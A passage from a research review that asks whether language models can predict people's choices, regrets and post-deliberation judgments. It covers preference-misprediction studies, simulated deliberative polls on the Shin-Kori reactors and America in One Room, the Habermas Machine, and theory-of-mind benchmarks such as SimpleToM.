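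The experiments differ on how often people regard breaking these rules as a mistake, and the rate seems to depend on the rule and on how researchers present the conflict. But they all show that researchers can't tell from the original choices which ones people will take back. A theory of rational choice can't predict this either. To identify conflict items in this domain, researchers have to ask the people who made the choices. Even then, people reconsider for only a minute or so, which is a modest form of considered judgment.

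The two designs would be easy to combine. A researcher could ask Ellis and Huang's agents to predict both a participant's first choices and the ones she settles on after seeing her inconsistencies. If the agent with past choices predicted the first choices more accurately than an agent without them, but the revised choices less accurately, past choices would be the better guide to what people do but not to what they endorse.

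### Mistaken accounts of one's own preferences

Written instructions can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI system to draft an email for them. They had GPT-5 write 16 scenarios that varied in the email's urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle a lot of work email each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose which one in each pair they would rather have help with. They then ranked the four features by how much each had mattered to them.

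Urgency had the top average rank, 2.06, with effort close behind at 2.18. However, only effort reliably predicted the choices. Across the scenarios, how strongly people wanted help had a correlation of about 0.6 with effort and about zero with urgency.

Lai and colleagues then predicted the 750 choices with different sets of weights. Weights based on people's rankings put 40% on urgency and 30% on effort, and predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly. Weights based on the choices themselves put nothing on urgency and 55% on effort, and predicted 61.3% correctly. Equal weights on all four features predicted 58.9% correctly, slightly better than the weights based on rankings.

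This is a failure of self-knowledge, but a smaller one than the title suggests. The two sets of weights differ by 27 correct predictions out of 750. The researchers derived the choice-based weights from all 750 comparisons, which probably inflates their accuracy. They also converted the rankings in a way that turned a tiny difference in average rank into a ten-point difference in weight, so some of the error came from the conversion rather than the participants.

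Urgency may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out in the averages. Participants seemed to want help with urgent emails when the request was routine but not when it was new, perhaps because they trusted the system with familiar tasks, though this pattern was not statistically significant. When participants explained individual choices as they made them, they mentioned urgency more than anything else, in about 20% of explanations. Looking back at the end, 66% of participants mentioned it.

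Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are more memorable, and that wanting help to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. If they are right, a model trained on such explanations would learn a flattering account of people's behaviour, much like the answers people give to quick survey questions. They recommend that designers rely on behaviour instead. That is good advice for predicting when people will accept help, but the participants never said when, on reflection, they would want it. Someone might, for example, accept help with every difficult email and still wish she had written more of them herself.

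### Choices between whole lives

A model may be able to predict a person's choices fairly well without any information about her. In the life-stories study, Abdel Haq and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's choices with almost 30,000 made by 2,907 Americans. The researchers randomly varied some details of the stories, including income and age at death. GPT-5.4 made its choices before the human results were published, so it could not have learned those results from its training data.

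Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first.

However, it didn't predict people's choices better than their own earlier choices did. Participants who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues explain this figure by supposing that people answer according to a settled preference about 70% of the time and otherwise at random. Both answers then reflect the settled preference in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of cases. In the other 51%, the two answers agree half the time by chance, which gives about 74% in all.

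The same reasoning gives the noise ceiling. A model that always predicted each person's settled preference would be right in the 70% of cases where people follow it and in half of the rest, for a total of 85%. A model that always predicted the life the majority preferred would reach about 71%, because on average about 80% of people share the majority's settled preference. GPT-5.4 came fairly close to 71%. To approach 85%, it would have to identify the people who disagree with the majority.

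Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to help it do so by supplying each person's age, sex and family situation, and then their answers to eight questions on topics such as money, work and risk. Neither made a meaningful difference. But Ellis and Huang's agents improved from 65% to 74% when given a person's past choices. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a few choices of the same kind may reveal more about a person than a general description does.

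The study also estimated how people trade one good against another. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, its choices implied that extra years of life were worth about 45% more, relative to income, than people's choices implied, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal values. When it reasoned first, its choices implied a value more than twice as high as people's did. So reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting which life people would choose, but worse at matching how much income they would give up for a longer life.

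We can't tell from this study whether the reasoning model was describing what people would think after more reflection, because participants weren't asked to reflect for longer. They might put more weight on a long life if they thought about it for an afternoon, but the model may simply have overused a number that appears in every story. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this problem. They can't yet tell whether the model has learned people's preferences or their shared biases, because a bias common to most participants would improve the model's score just as a common preference would.

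### Social media sessions that people regret

Regret is closer to endorsement than a choice is, because it includes a judgment that something else would have been better. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which social media sessions people would regret. For a week, 21 people, mostly undergraduates, had an app on their phones that recorded which apps they used and when, and wore a smartwatch that recorded their heart rate, movement and skin temperature. When they left a social media app, they received a short survey on how much they regretted the session, from 1 to 7, and whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. The researchers analysed 1,445 sessions.

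The gap between intended and actual use was the strongest predictor of regret. When the two were modelled separately, the gap had a coefficient of 0.76 and session length had one of 0.36. When both were in the same model, the gap's coefficient barely changed, at 0.72, while that for length fell to 0.18. Someone may regret spending ten minutes on an app she opened only to look something up, yet not regret an hour she meant to spend there talking to friends. A platform that measured only time spent could not tell which session the person regretted, just as it could not tell Ana from Ben in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

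The phone and watch data could not show this gap because they did not include what the person had intended. The researchers learned of it only by asking after the session, in the same survey as the question about regret. Someone who felt bad about a session may have been more likely to say that it had gone on too long, so that feeling could explain part of the relationship between the two answers. Asking people what they planned to do before they started would avoid this problem and give a model the information in time to use it.

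Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret before each session began, without any reported intentions. They counted a session as regretted if its regret rating was above that person's median. They measured accuracy as how often the model gave a regretted session a higher risk than a session that was not regretted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

With training data from the same person, the model scored 0.73 using the phone records and 0.74 with the watch added. Without such data, it scored only 0.54 and 0.56. Even the better scores are probably too high. Only five of the 21 participants reached 0.70 with the phone records, so for most people the forecasts were worse than the average suggests. The researchers also divided each person's sessions between training and testing at random, so the model could learn from other sessions on the same day, including later ones. Its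 most useful inputs included the day of the study and that day's screen time, so it may have partly been detecting bad days rather than predicting individual bad sessions.

Interviews with 16 of the participants suggest that regret doesn't always come afterwards. Some lost track of time, such as one who opened her phone to relax before bed and found that two hours had passed. But others knew while they were scrolling that they were avoiding work, and carried on. "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it," one said. A system could learn of this disapproval by asking people during the session, but not just by recording how long they scrolled.

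### What a model could learn from each source

Of these sources, choices are the best predictor of further choices, and two or three can reveal something about a person that her own description leaves out. But choices alone don't show which ones were lapses. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants identified their lapses only when someone showed them the conflict.

Statements can contain something that choices don't, such as a rule that a person wants to follow but often breaks. They may therefore predict endorsement better than their slightly lower scores on choices suggest. But people leave things out and misreport their reasons, and the wording of the question matters. Khambatta and colleagues asked people what they would *ideally* want to read, while Lai and colleagues asked people to rank what had influenced them.

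Regret comes too late to help with the choice that caused it, so a model has to learn from past regrets, which may not resemble future ones. Systems that ask for feedback again later could collect far more of this evidence. But regret also depends on luck. Someone who chose the better lottery in Herweg and colleagues' example could get nothing, see that the other would have paid €30, and regret her choice intensely, even if she would make the same choice again tomorrow. A model trained to minimise regret might steer her towards the worse lottery. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much she would, on reflection, value avoiding regret.

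Ellis and Huang also gave some agents both the past choices and the instructions, and looked at cases where the two had led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute this difference to how the companies train their models. For Claude, the choices were right slightly more often, so favoring the instructions was a disadvantage on their test. It might have been an advantage if they had scored the agents on what the participants would endorse.

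## Can models predict what people think after deliberation?

The participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment reconsidered their choices for a minute or so. A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people much longer. The organisers first conduct an ordinary survey of a representative sample of the public. They then give the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together to talk in moderated groups and hear from experts who disagree. Afterwards, the participants answer the same questions again.

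The second answers people give in deliberative polls, after they have had information, time and argument, are the closest thing researchers have to a large record of considered judgments. But the organisers choose the briefing and the experts, and different choices might have led to different conclusions. The record is also still small because, as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out, deliberative polls take a lot of participants' time and are hard to run with large groups.

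In a deliberative poll, people answer the same question before and after deliberating, so researchers can compare how accurately a model predicts each set of answers. If the model predicted the first set well and the second badly, it would be better at predicting stated preferences than considered judgments. This is related to the prediction gap but differs from it, because a survey answer about a power station is a stated opinion rather than a decision to build one.

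### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used this poll to test six language models. For each model, the researchers built 498 persona agents from the records of real people who answered the poll's first survey. They picked the records so that the group matched the poll's panel in age, sex and initial opinion. The model received each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the person's opinion about the reactors.

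The agents answered the question first with no information, then after reading a short summary of each side's case, and finally after three rounds of written discussion in groups of six. Jang and colleagues compared these answers with the panel's at the matching stages: before it had any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

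| | At first | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, but all six models predicted a majority for halting it. The models had also mispredicted the panel's initial opinions, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Their average error was about 17 percentage points at first, 16 after the panel received information and 18 after discussion. Claude Haiku 5.5 became much less accurate, while Qwen 3.8 Flash halved its error. Overall, the models predicted this public's opinions about as badly before deliberation as after it, so the poll doesn't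 show a gap between the two.

The early errors fit the rest of the study, in which Jang and colleagues gave 640 invented Korean personas eight questions from national surveys and the six models missed the real percentages by an average of 23 to 31 points. The personas' answers were also too alike. When GPT-6 Sol answered three of the environmental questions in their original format, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. This result is much worse than SimBench's high scores on American opinion surveys would suggest, although a set of American personas did no better in this format.

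At first, two models overstated support for resuming and four understated it, but after discussion all six understated it. The summaries may be partly responsible, because when the agents read them, support for resuming fell in five of the six models. Jang and colleagues wrote the summaries and made them almost equal in length, but the one for halting ends by weighing the two cases and concluding that the long-term risk exceeds the sunk cost, while the one for resuming ends with a point about air pollution. The panel heard from real advocates for both sides over a much longer period.

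The panel's stable percentages also hide a large drop in indecision, from 35.8% of the panel at first to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When Jang and colleagues let the agents reserve judgment, indecision fell in all six models too, although the starting levels ranged from 11% to 67%. The models therefore reproduced the general tendency of deliberation to reduce indecision, but not the side that most people would take.

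Shin-Kori is not an ideal case for finding a prediction gap. Among people who took a side, the split hardly changed, so a forecaster who knew the first result and predicted no change would have missed the final one by only about two points. The people who changed their minds would be the most useful test of whether a model can predict considered judgments, but outsiders cannot identify them because the organisers released individual answers only for the first survey.

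### Do simulated discussions change minds for the right reasons?

A model could predict the outcome of a deliberation by simulating it, as Jang and colleagues' agents did. For the simulation to be informative, the agents' opinions should depend on what the other agents tell them. The researchers checked this with a control they call a sealed monologue, in which each agent wrote as many contributions as in the simulated deliberation but saw only its own.

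In the Shin-Kori test, the final percentages after monologues were within nine points of those after discussion. The results were similar when the researchers ran discussions about the other policy questions, starting each group of six with three agents on each side. Between 41% and 50% of agents changed sides during discussions, compared with 39% to 44% during monologues. The discussions affected individual groups somewhat, especially on the question that divided the personas most, but in five of the six models the average outcome was nearly the same without them.

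The transcripts gave little sign of this. Two other language models rated the discussions as respectful and increasingly responsive to earlier points. But the monologues scored at least as well as the discussions on the quality of their reasons, and discussions in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as those in which someone did.

Reminding an agent of a position had a far greater effect than letting it hear from others. In the policy discussions, 40–49% of agents changed sides if nothing reminded them of their original answer. One line restating that answer before they first spoke cut this to 0–15%. In the Shin-Kori test, the researchers instead told each agent which side the real person had taken in the first survey, unless that person had been undecided. The final percentages then moved closer to the panel's, to 43–54%, mainly because the agents adopted whichever side they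 were given. Of the many agents that had picked the other side after reading the summaries, 88–100% ended up on the side in the reminder.

Another experiment gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. Among GPT-6 Sol's agents, 93% switched sides when told the argument came from their own previous turn, 75% when given no source, 34% when told it came from an expert, and 18% when told it came from another participant. The agents seemed to be trying to stay consistent with what they had apparently said. People do this too, but someone who accepts an argument only because she thinks she made it hasn't considered it very carefully.

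It is less clear how far this differs from the real panel. The panel's split was almost identical before and after the three-day session, and we can't tell from the published percentages how much its members influenced one another. The simulated discussions were also much more limited than the real ones. They had no moderators and no experts to question, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning.

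Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compares simulated and human groups more directly, using 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents rated a list of considerations and ranked some policies, before and after talking. Flechtner scored each group on whether its members' reasons fitted their conclusions. For every pair of members, the measure takes the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their policy rankings, and finds the difference:

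score = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations)

Suppose two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.3. The difference is 0.5, and a group made up entirely of such pairs would score 0. Two people who disagree about everything can still score 1, as long as they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations.

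This score reliably rises when human assemblies go well. In the simulated groups, it rose only slightly, and mostly on practical rather than ethical questions. The simulated groups also started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, and their views then moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together.

These studies are good evidence against using current models to act out a deliberation, but predicting its result doesn't require acting it out. A political scientist could make a decent forecast of a deliberative poll without imagining every conversation. When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, without a persona, all six gave the correct answer, that the Shin-Kori panel had recommended resuming construction. The result was presumably in their training data, so their answers aren't evidence of foresight. Its presence there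 didn't obviously distort the simulations, since no model came more than two points closer to the panel when the researchers gave the reactors a fictional name. A fair test of forecasting would use a poll held after the models' training data ended.

### America in One Room

In 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, built a persona for each voter from 13 details, such as party, age and income. The models answered the poll's questions as these personas, with and without a balanced briefing. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as each of the 526 voters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of those questions as each voter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each answered 20 questions as 100 of the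 voters.

The most striking results concern five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 10, and Wali and Tayyab treat a higher average as more hostile. The real voters' average fell by 0.21 after deliberation. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's average rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's barely changed, at +0.02. Gemini's fell by 1.36, Claude's by 1.04 and Llama's by 1.42, five to seven times as much as the voters'. Wali and Tayyab conclude that all five models fail to revise their beliefs as people do.

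The figure of five to seven times is too high because the averages combine ratings of four hostile statements with ratings of a friendly one, about "good reasons", without reversing the friendly statement's scale. The table shows the average ratings before and after.

| Statement about "those people" | Real voters | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | 5.97 → 5.96 | 4.75 → 6.03 | 6.22 → 5.03 |
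| They believe some untrue things | 7.67 → 7.37 | 4.47 → 4.93 | 5.73 → 3.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | 6.03 → 4.61 | 5.54 → 5.71 | 6.87 → 3.63 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side has better ones | 5.02 → 6.02 | 7.59 → 7.51 | 5.54 → 5.43 |
| They are looking out for their own interests | 7.52 → 7.17 | 7.16 → 7.83 | 7.69 → 7.82 |

The voters became a full point more willing to say that their opponents had good reasons, but the original average counts this as an increase in hostility. When that statement is reverse-scored, the voters' hostility fell by about 0.62. Gemini predicted a fall of 1.31, about twice as large, and GPT-5.1 still wrongly predicted a rise of 0.53. Claude and Llama probably also overestimated the fall by a factor of about two, if their ratings of that statement changed as little as Gemini's did.

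A more basic problem with the comparison, which Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, is that the voters went through a full deliberation event, with moderated small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts, while the models in the main test read only a briefing. This matters most for questions about the other party, because meeting opponents and finding them reasonable is an obvious way to become less hostile to them. Reading about the parties' disagreements might not have the same effect, and could even make some people angrier. Without a group of voters who only read the briefing, we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 wrongly predicted the effect of reading it.

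An additional experiment gives this explanation some support. When Wali and Tayyab added comments from other simulated participants to the briefing, GPT-5.1's average rise in hostility shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, and it moved in the wrong direction on one of the five statements instead of four. But the same change nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot, so making the procedure more realistic doesn't reliably do the same for the answers.

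Two further checks suggest that the models' shifts are a poor measure of changes in belief. In one, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about subjects such as chess and the history of pasta. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than voters' hostility fell after the whole event. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, which seems right. The result also shows that adding a long text to the question, even an unrelated one, can change the answer substantially.

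In the other check, they replaced "those people" with the name of the opposing party and left out the independents. Gemini's fall in hostility shrank from 1.36 to 0.34, close to the voters' original figure, and GPT-5.1's rise shrank from 0.50 to 0.24. So much of the error seems to depend on a vague phrase that the voters could interpret from its context. When the question named the persona's *own* party, GPT-5.1 became much less critical of it and Gemini became more critical. Wali and Tayyab argue that the models are following stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing, though they note that what happens inside a model can't be determined from its answers alone.

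As with the Shin-Kori poll, the prediction gap depends on how close the models came to people's answers at each stage, not on whether their predictions changed by the right amount. On the five statements, GPT-5.1's average error fell from about 1.6 points before deliberation to 1.2 after it, even though its predictions moved in the wrong direction, because it had started out assuming too little hostility. Gemini's error rose from 0.7 to 1.4. Five statements and two models with opposite results are too few for a general conclusion, but GPT-5.1's results show that a model can fail to predict how deliberation changes people's answers without being worse at predicting their considered answers than their initial ones.

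GPT-5.1 also did better on policy. Its answers moved in the opposite direction from the voters' on 12 of 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five statements about opponents. Some of the other 35 answers may hardly have moved, but if the model had been guessing the direction, it would probably have been wrong about half the time. Wali and Tayyab ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026, without extended reasoning and with each answer limited to a single number. Newer models that can reason before answering might do considerably better.

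### Predicting agreement in the Habermas Machine

None of the models in these two tests was specially trained to predict what people think after a discussion. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which did have related training, helps small groups find common ground by writing statements their members are likely to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

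Each participant privately writes a short opinion. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements. For each person and draft, a reward model uses the person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with the draft. The system turns these predictions into a predicted ranking of the drafts for each person, then combines the rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised one.

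Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained an earlier version of the reward model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Each participant rated six statements, which gave the model 15 pairs to learn from. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one also takes the rater's opinion on the issue as input. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of people who were too inconsistent.

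Several results suggest that these predictions are useful. In the 2022 study, participants agreed more with statements the reward model helped select than with statements from the same generator without that selection, although the difference was modest. The statements also seemed to reflect individual participants' opinions. When the system left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the statement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the statement's quality hardly changed.

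In the 2024 study, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the predicted election contributed most to people's endorsement. The reward model was built on an old and fairly small language model, but it worked better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given instructions but no special training. This suggests that the right training data can make up for a weaker model when predicting endorsement.

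However, "endorse" means less here than approval on reflection. A round took about 15 minutes, including five minutes to write an opinion, and participants received no briefing or expert evidence. They had thought about the question for longer than most survey respondents do and had read statements that drew on other people's views, so their ratings fall between stated preferences and considered judgments. Tessler and colleagues also note that someone may endorse a group statement because it fairly describes a disagreement, without sharing every view in it.

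People's own positions changed. In a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Across the main experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side also increased, in one case from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge in this way, so the statements seem to have helped people agree.

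The reward model's task was to predict how people would rank the statements. It could have done this well and still been poor at predicting how people's positions would change. The data are public, so researchers could check whether someone's written opinion predicts their position after the discussion as well as it predicts their position before it. This test would have an advantage over Shin-Kori because it could use the answers of individuals who changed their minds.

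The system also influences the judgments it tries to predict. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the views of others in their group. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that biased statements had pushed people in a particular direction and found none. Still, a system that chooses statements for their appeal could learn what people find easy to accept instead of what they would conclude from the best arguments. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who argue that endorsement is too narrow a measure of good deliberation and that people must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them.

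In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) went further and trained language models to take part on people's behalf. They fine-tuned the models on data from these group discussions, in which participants write an opinion and then criticise a draft statement, and concluded that training such representatives is feasible. They define a good representative as one that leads the group to a result its members would value as much as the result they would have reached with the person taking part, even if the representative writes something different from what that person would have written.

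That standard is sensible for group decisions, but meeting it is easier than predicting what each person thinks. Suppose four members of a group support a lower speed limit and the fifth is undecided. If the fifth member's representative wrongly speaks in favour, the group's final statement may not change. The representative would then count as good in that discussion, even though it had misjudged the only person whose view was hard to predict.

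### Patients who cannot say what they want

Doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment for a patient who can't communicate and has left no instructions. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" for such cases in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and preferences in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would then use facts about a patient, such as age, education and religion, to estimate which treatment she would probably want.

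One objection is that a prediction based on similar people doesn't respect the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that, on this view, treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not the preferences of people who share her age or income. Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient's life, such as her social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea against critics, but researchers have yet to build the system it describes.

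Personal data would help answer the objection about autonomy, but it might not reveal the patient's considered judgment. A healthy person may state a preference about life on a ventilator in a survey without knowing much about ventilators. Her social media posts may be even weaker evidence of what she would decide after a doctor explained the likely outcomes and she discussed them with her family. A model could predict her usual opinions accurately and still recommend a treatment she would have refused after those conversations.

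Researchers could look for this problem among patients who are still able to decide. They could ask a model to predict both a patient's first reaction to the options and her decision after counselling, then compare its accuracy on the two. They would have to do this before doctors relied on the model, because a patient who has permanently lost the ability to decide can't correct its mistakes.

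## What theory-of-mind tests show about predicting and understanding people

To predict what a patient would decide after counselling, a model would have to work out what she believes, what she wants and how new information would change her choice. *Theory of mind* is the ability to infer people's beliefs and desires and use them to predict what they will do. Psychologists developed tests of it for children, and researchers have since given many of these tests to language models.

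The classic theory-of-mind test is a false-belief task. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The task is to predict where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Anyone who answers "the box" has confused where Sally believes the marble is with where it actually is.

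This item requires the test-taker to predict what someone will do. In other tests, the test-taker must say what someone believes, or identify the belief or desire that explains a described action. The most demanding tests require the test-taker to use the inference, such as to change another person's mind.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that a model can pass the marble task without thinking about beliefs, just by knowing that people tend to look for things where they last saw them. Early language models often passed the task but failed when researchers changed small details. More recent models do better. In one experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. In every version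 of the task, GPT-5 assigned nearly 100% to the container that matched the character's false belief. GPT-4o assigned it only 43% in one version.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what she does

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use what they infer about a person's beliefs to predict that person's behaviour. The benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

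Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay, and paying is reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
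| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

If models had learned how people behave without learning what they think, we would expect the opposite pattern. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was no better than the much older Claude 3 Opus at predicting what the character would do (both scored 64.4%), so general progress had not closed the gap by then. Current models are far more capable than GPT-5 and may score much higher.

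The second question has only two options, and Gu and colleagues wrote the wrong one to be what the character would do if she knew the hidden fact. A wrong answer about Mary therefore matches what Harsanyi would call her informed preference instead of her actual one. This means that the models' wrong predictions often correctly described what people would have wanted to do if they had known.

This is probably an accident. The simplest explanation is that the models used a fact from the story and overlooked that the character didn't know it. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would be worried about safety, and predicted a call to animal control instead of an offer to help. Its reasoning included nothing about what the neighbour would endorse.

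The difference between the first and third columns may also be exaggerated. The character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that always answered "no" or "not reasonable" would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the third. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on the first question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, so the smaller model's score seems to reflect a habit of saying "no" more than an understanding of what the character knows. A bias toward negative answers doesn't explain the second column, though, because both answers to that question are actions.

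When Gu and colleagues included a model's answer to the first question in the prompt for the others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on reasonableness. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on reasonableness. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, and slightly lowered Llama-3.1-405B's score on behaviour. The models often had the information they needed but didn't use it until the prompt included it. The same problem could affect predictions of endorsement if a model has information that a user disapproves of her own habit but doesn't use it unless a question mentions it.

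Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than comparable models without reasoning, and that making o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, as its title states. In SimpleToM, the two models with the best overall scores were reasoning models, but o1-mini, which also reasons, did worse than GPT-4 at predicting behaviour.

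### Do a model's predictions and explanations agree?

If a model predicts people's actions by understanding what they want, it should also be able to infer what they want from what they do. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple scenario. Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what Jason believes is in each container, what is really there and which fruits he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open.

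The researchers ran all 243 combinations. GPT-4o's predictions most closely matched a set of rules in which Jason considers his beliefs, his tastes and the effort of walking. The test is fairly easy, because Jason should open the nearby box in 85% of cases. They then reversed the task by telling GPT-4o which container Jason had chosen and asking what he liked, what he believed, or both.

To check whether the two sets of answers agreed, they used Bayes' rule to turn the predictions of actions into predictions of desires. With Jason's beliefs held fixed, the rule is:

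P(desire given action) ∝ P(action given desire) × P(desire)

Suppose Jason believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. He may like both fruits, only apples, or only oranges, and these three possibilities are equally likely before he moves. The probabilities in the middle column of this example are invented.

| Jason's tastes | Predicted chance that he walks to the basket | Chance that he has these tastes, if he does |
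|---|---|---|
| Likes both | 20% | 17% |
| Likes only apples | 10% | 8% |
| Likes only oranges | 90% | 75% |

The last column is each figure in the middle column divided by their total, 120%. A model that made these predictions should conclude that a man who crosses the room for the basket probably likes only oranges. If it gave that explanation a 30% chance, it would be inconsistent with its own predictions. The model doesn't have to think as people do to pass this test. A model that expected Jason to walk towards fruit he hates would pass if it also inferred hatred when he walked. The calculation gives a definite answer because the predictions already contain an assumption about how desires lead to actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks.

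GPT-4o failed the test. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that its direct answers had no positive correlation with the calculated ones in the fruit world. The researchers also wrote an equivalent story about a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has tastes and beliefs about action films and romances. In this story, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 when GPT-4o had to infer both. The researchers also checked whether the inferred beliefs and desires would lead GPT-4o to predict the original action. They did 81–89% of the time in the film story, but this is a looser test because many different combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same action.

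GPT-4o's answers to equivalent questions in the two stories also did not reliably match, and they were least consistent about what people want. The correlation was 0.78 for inferred beliefs, 0.48 for predicted actions, and 0.18 for inferred desires.

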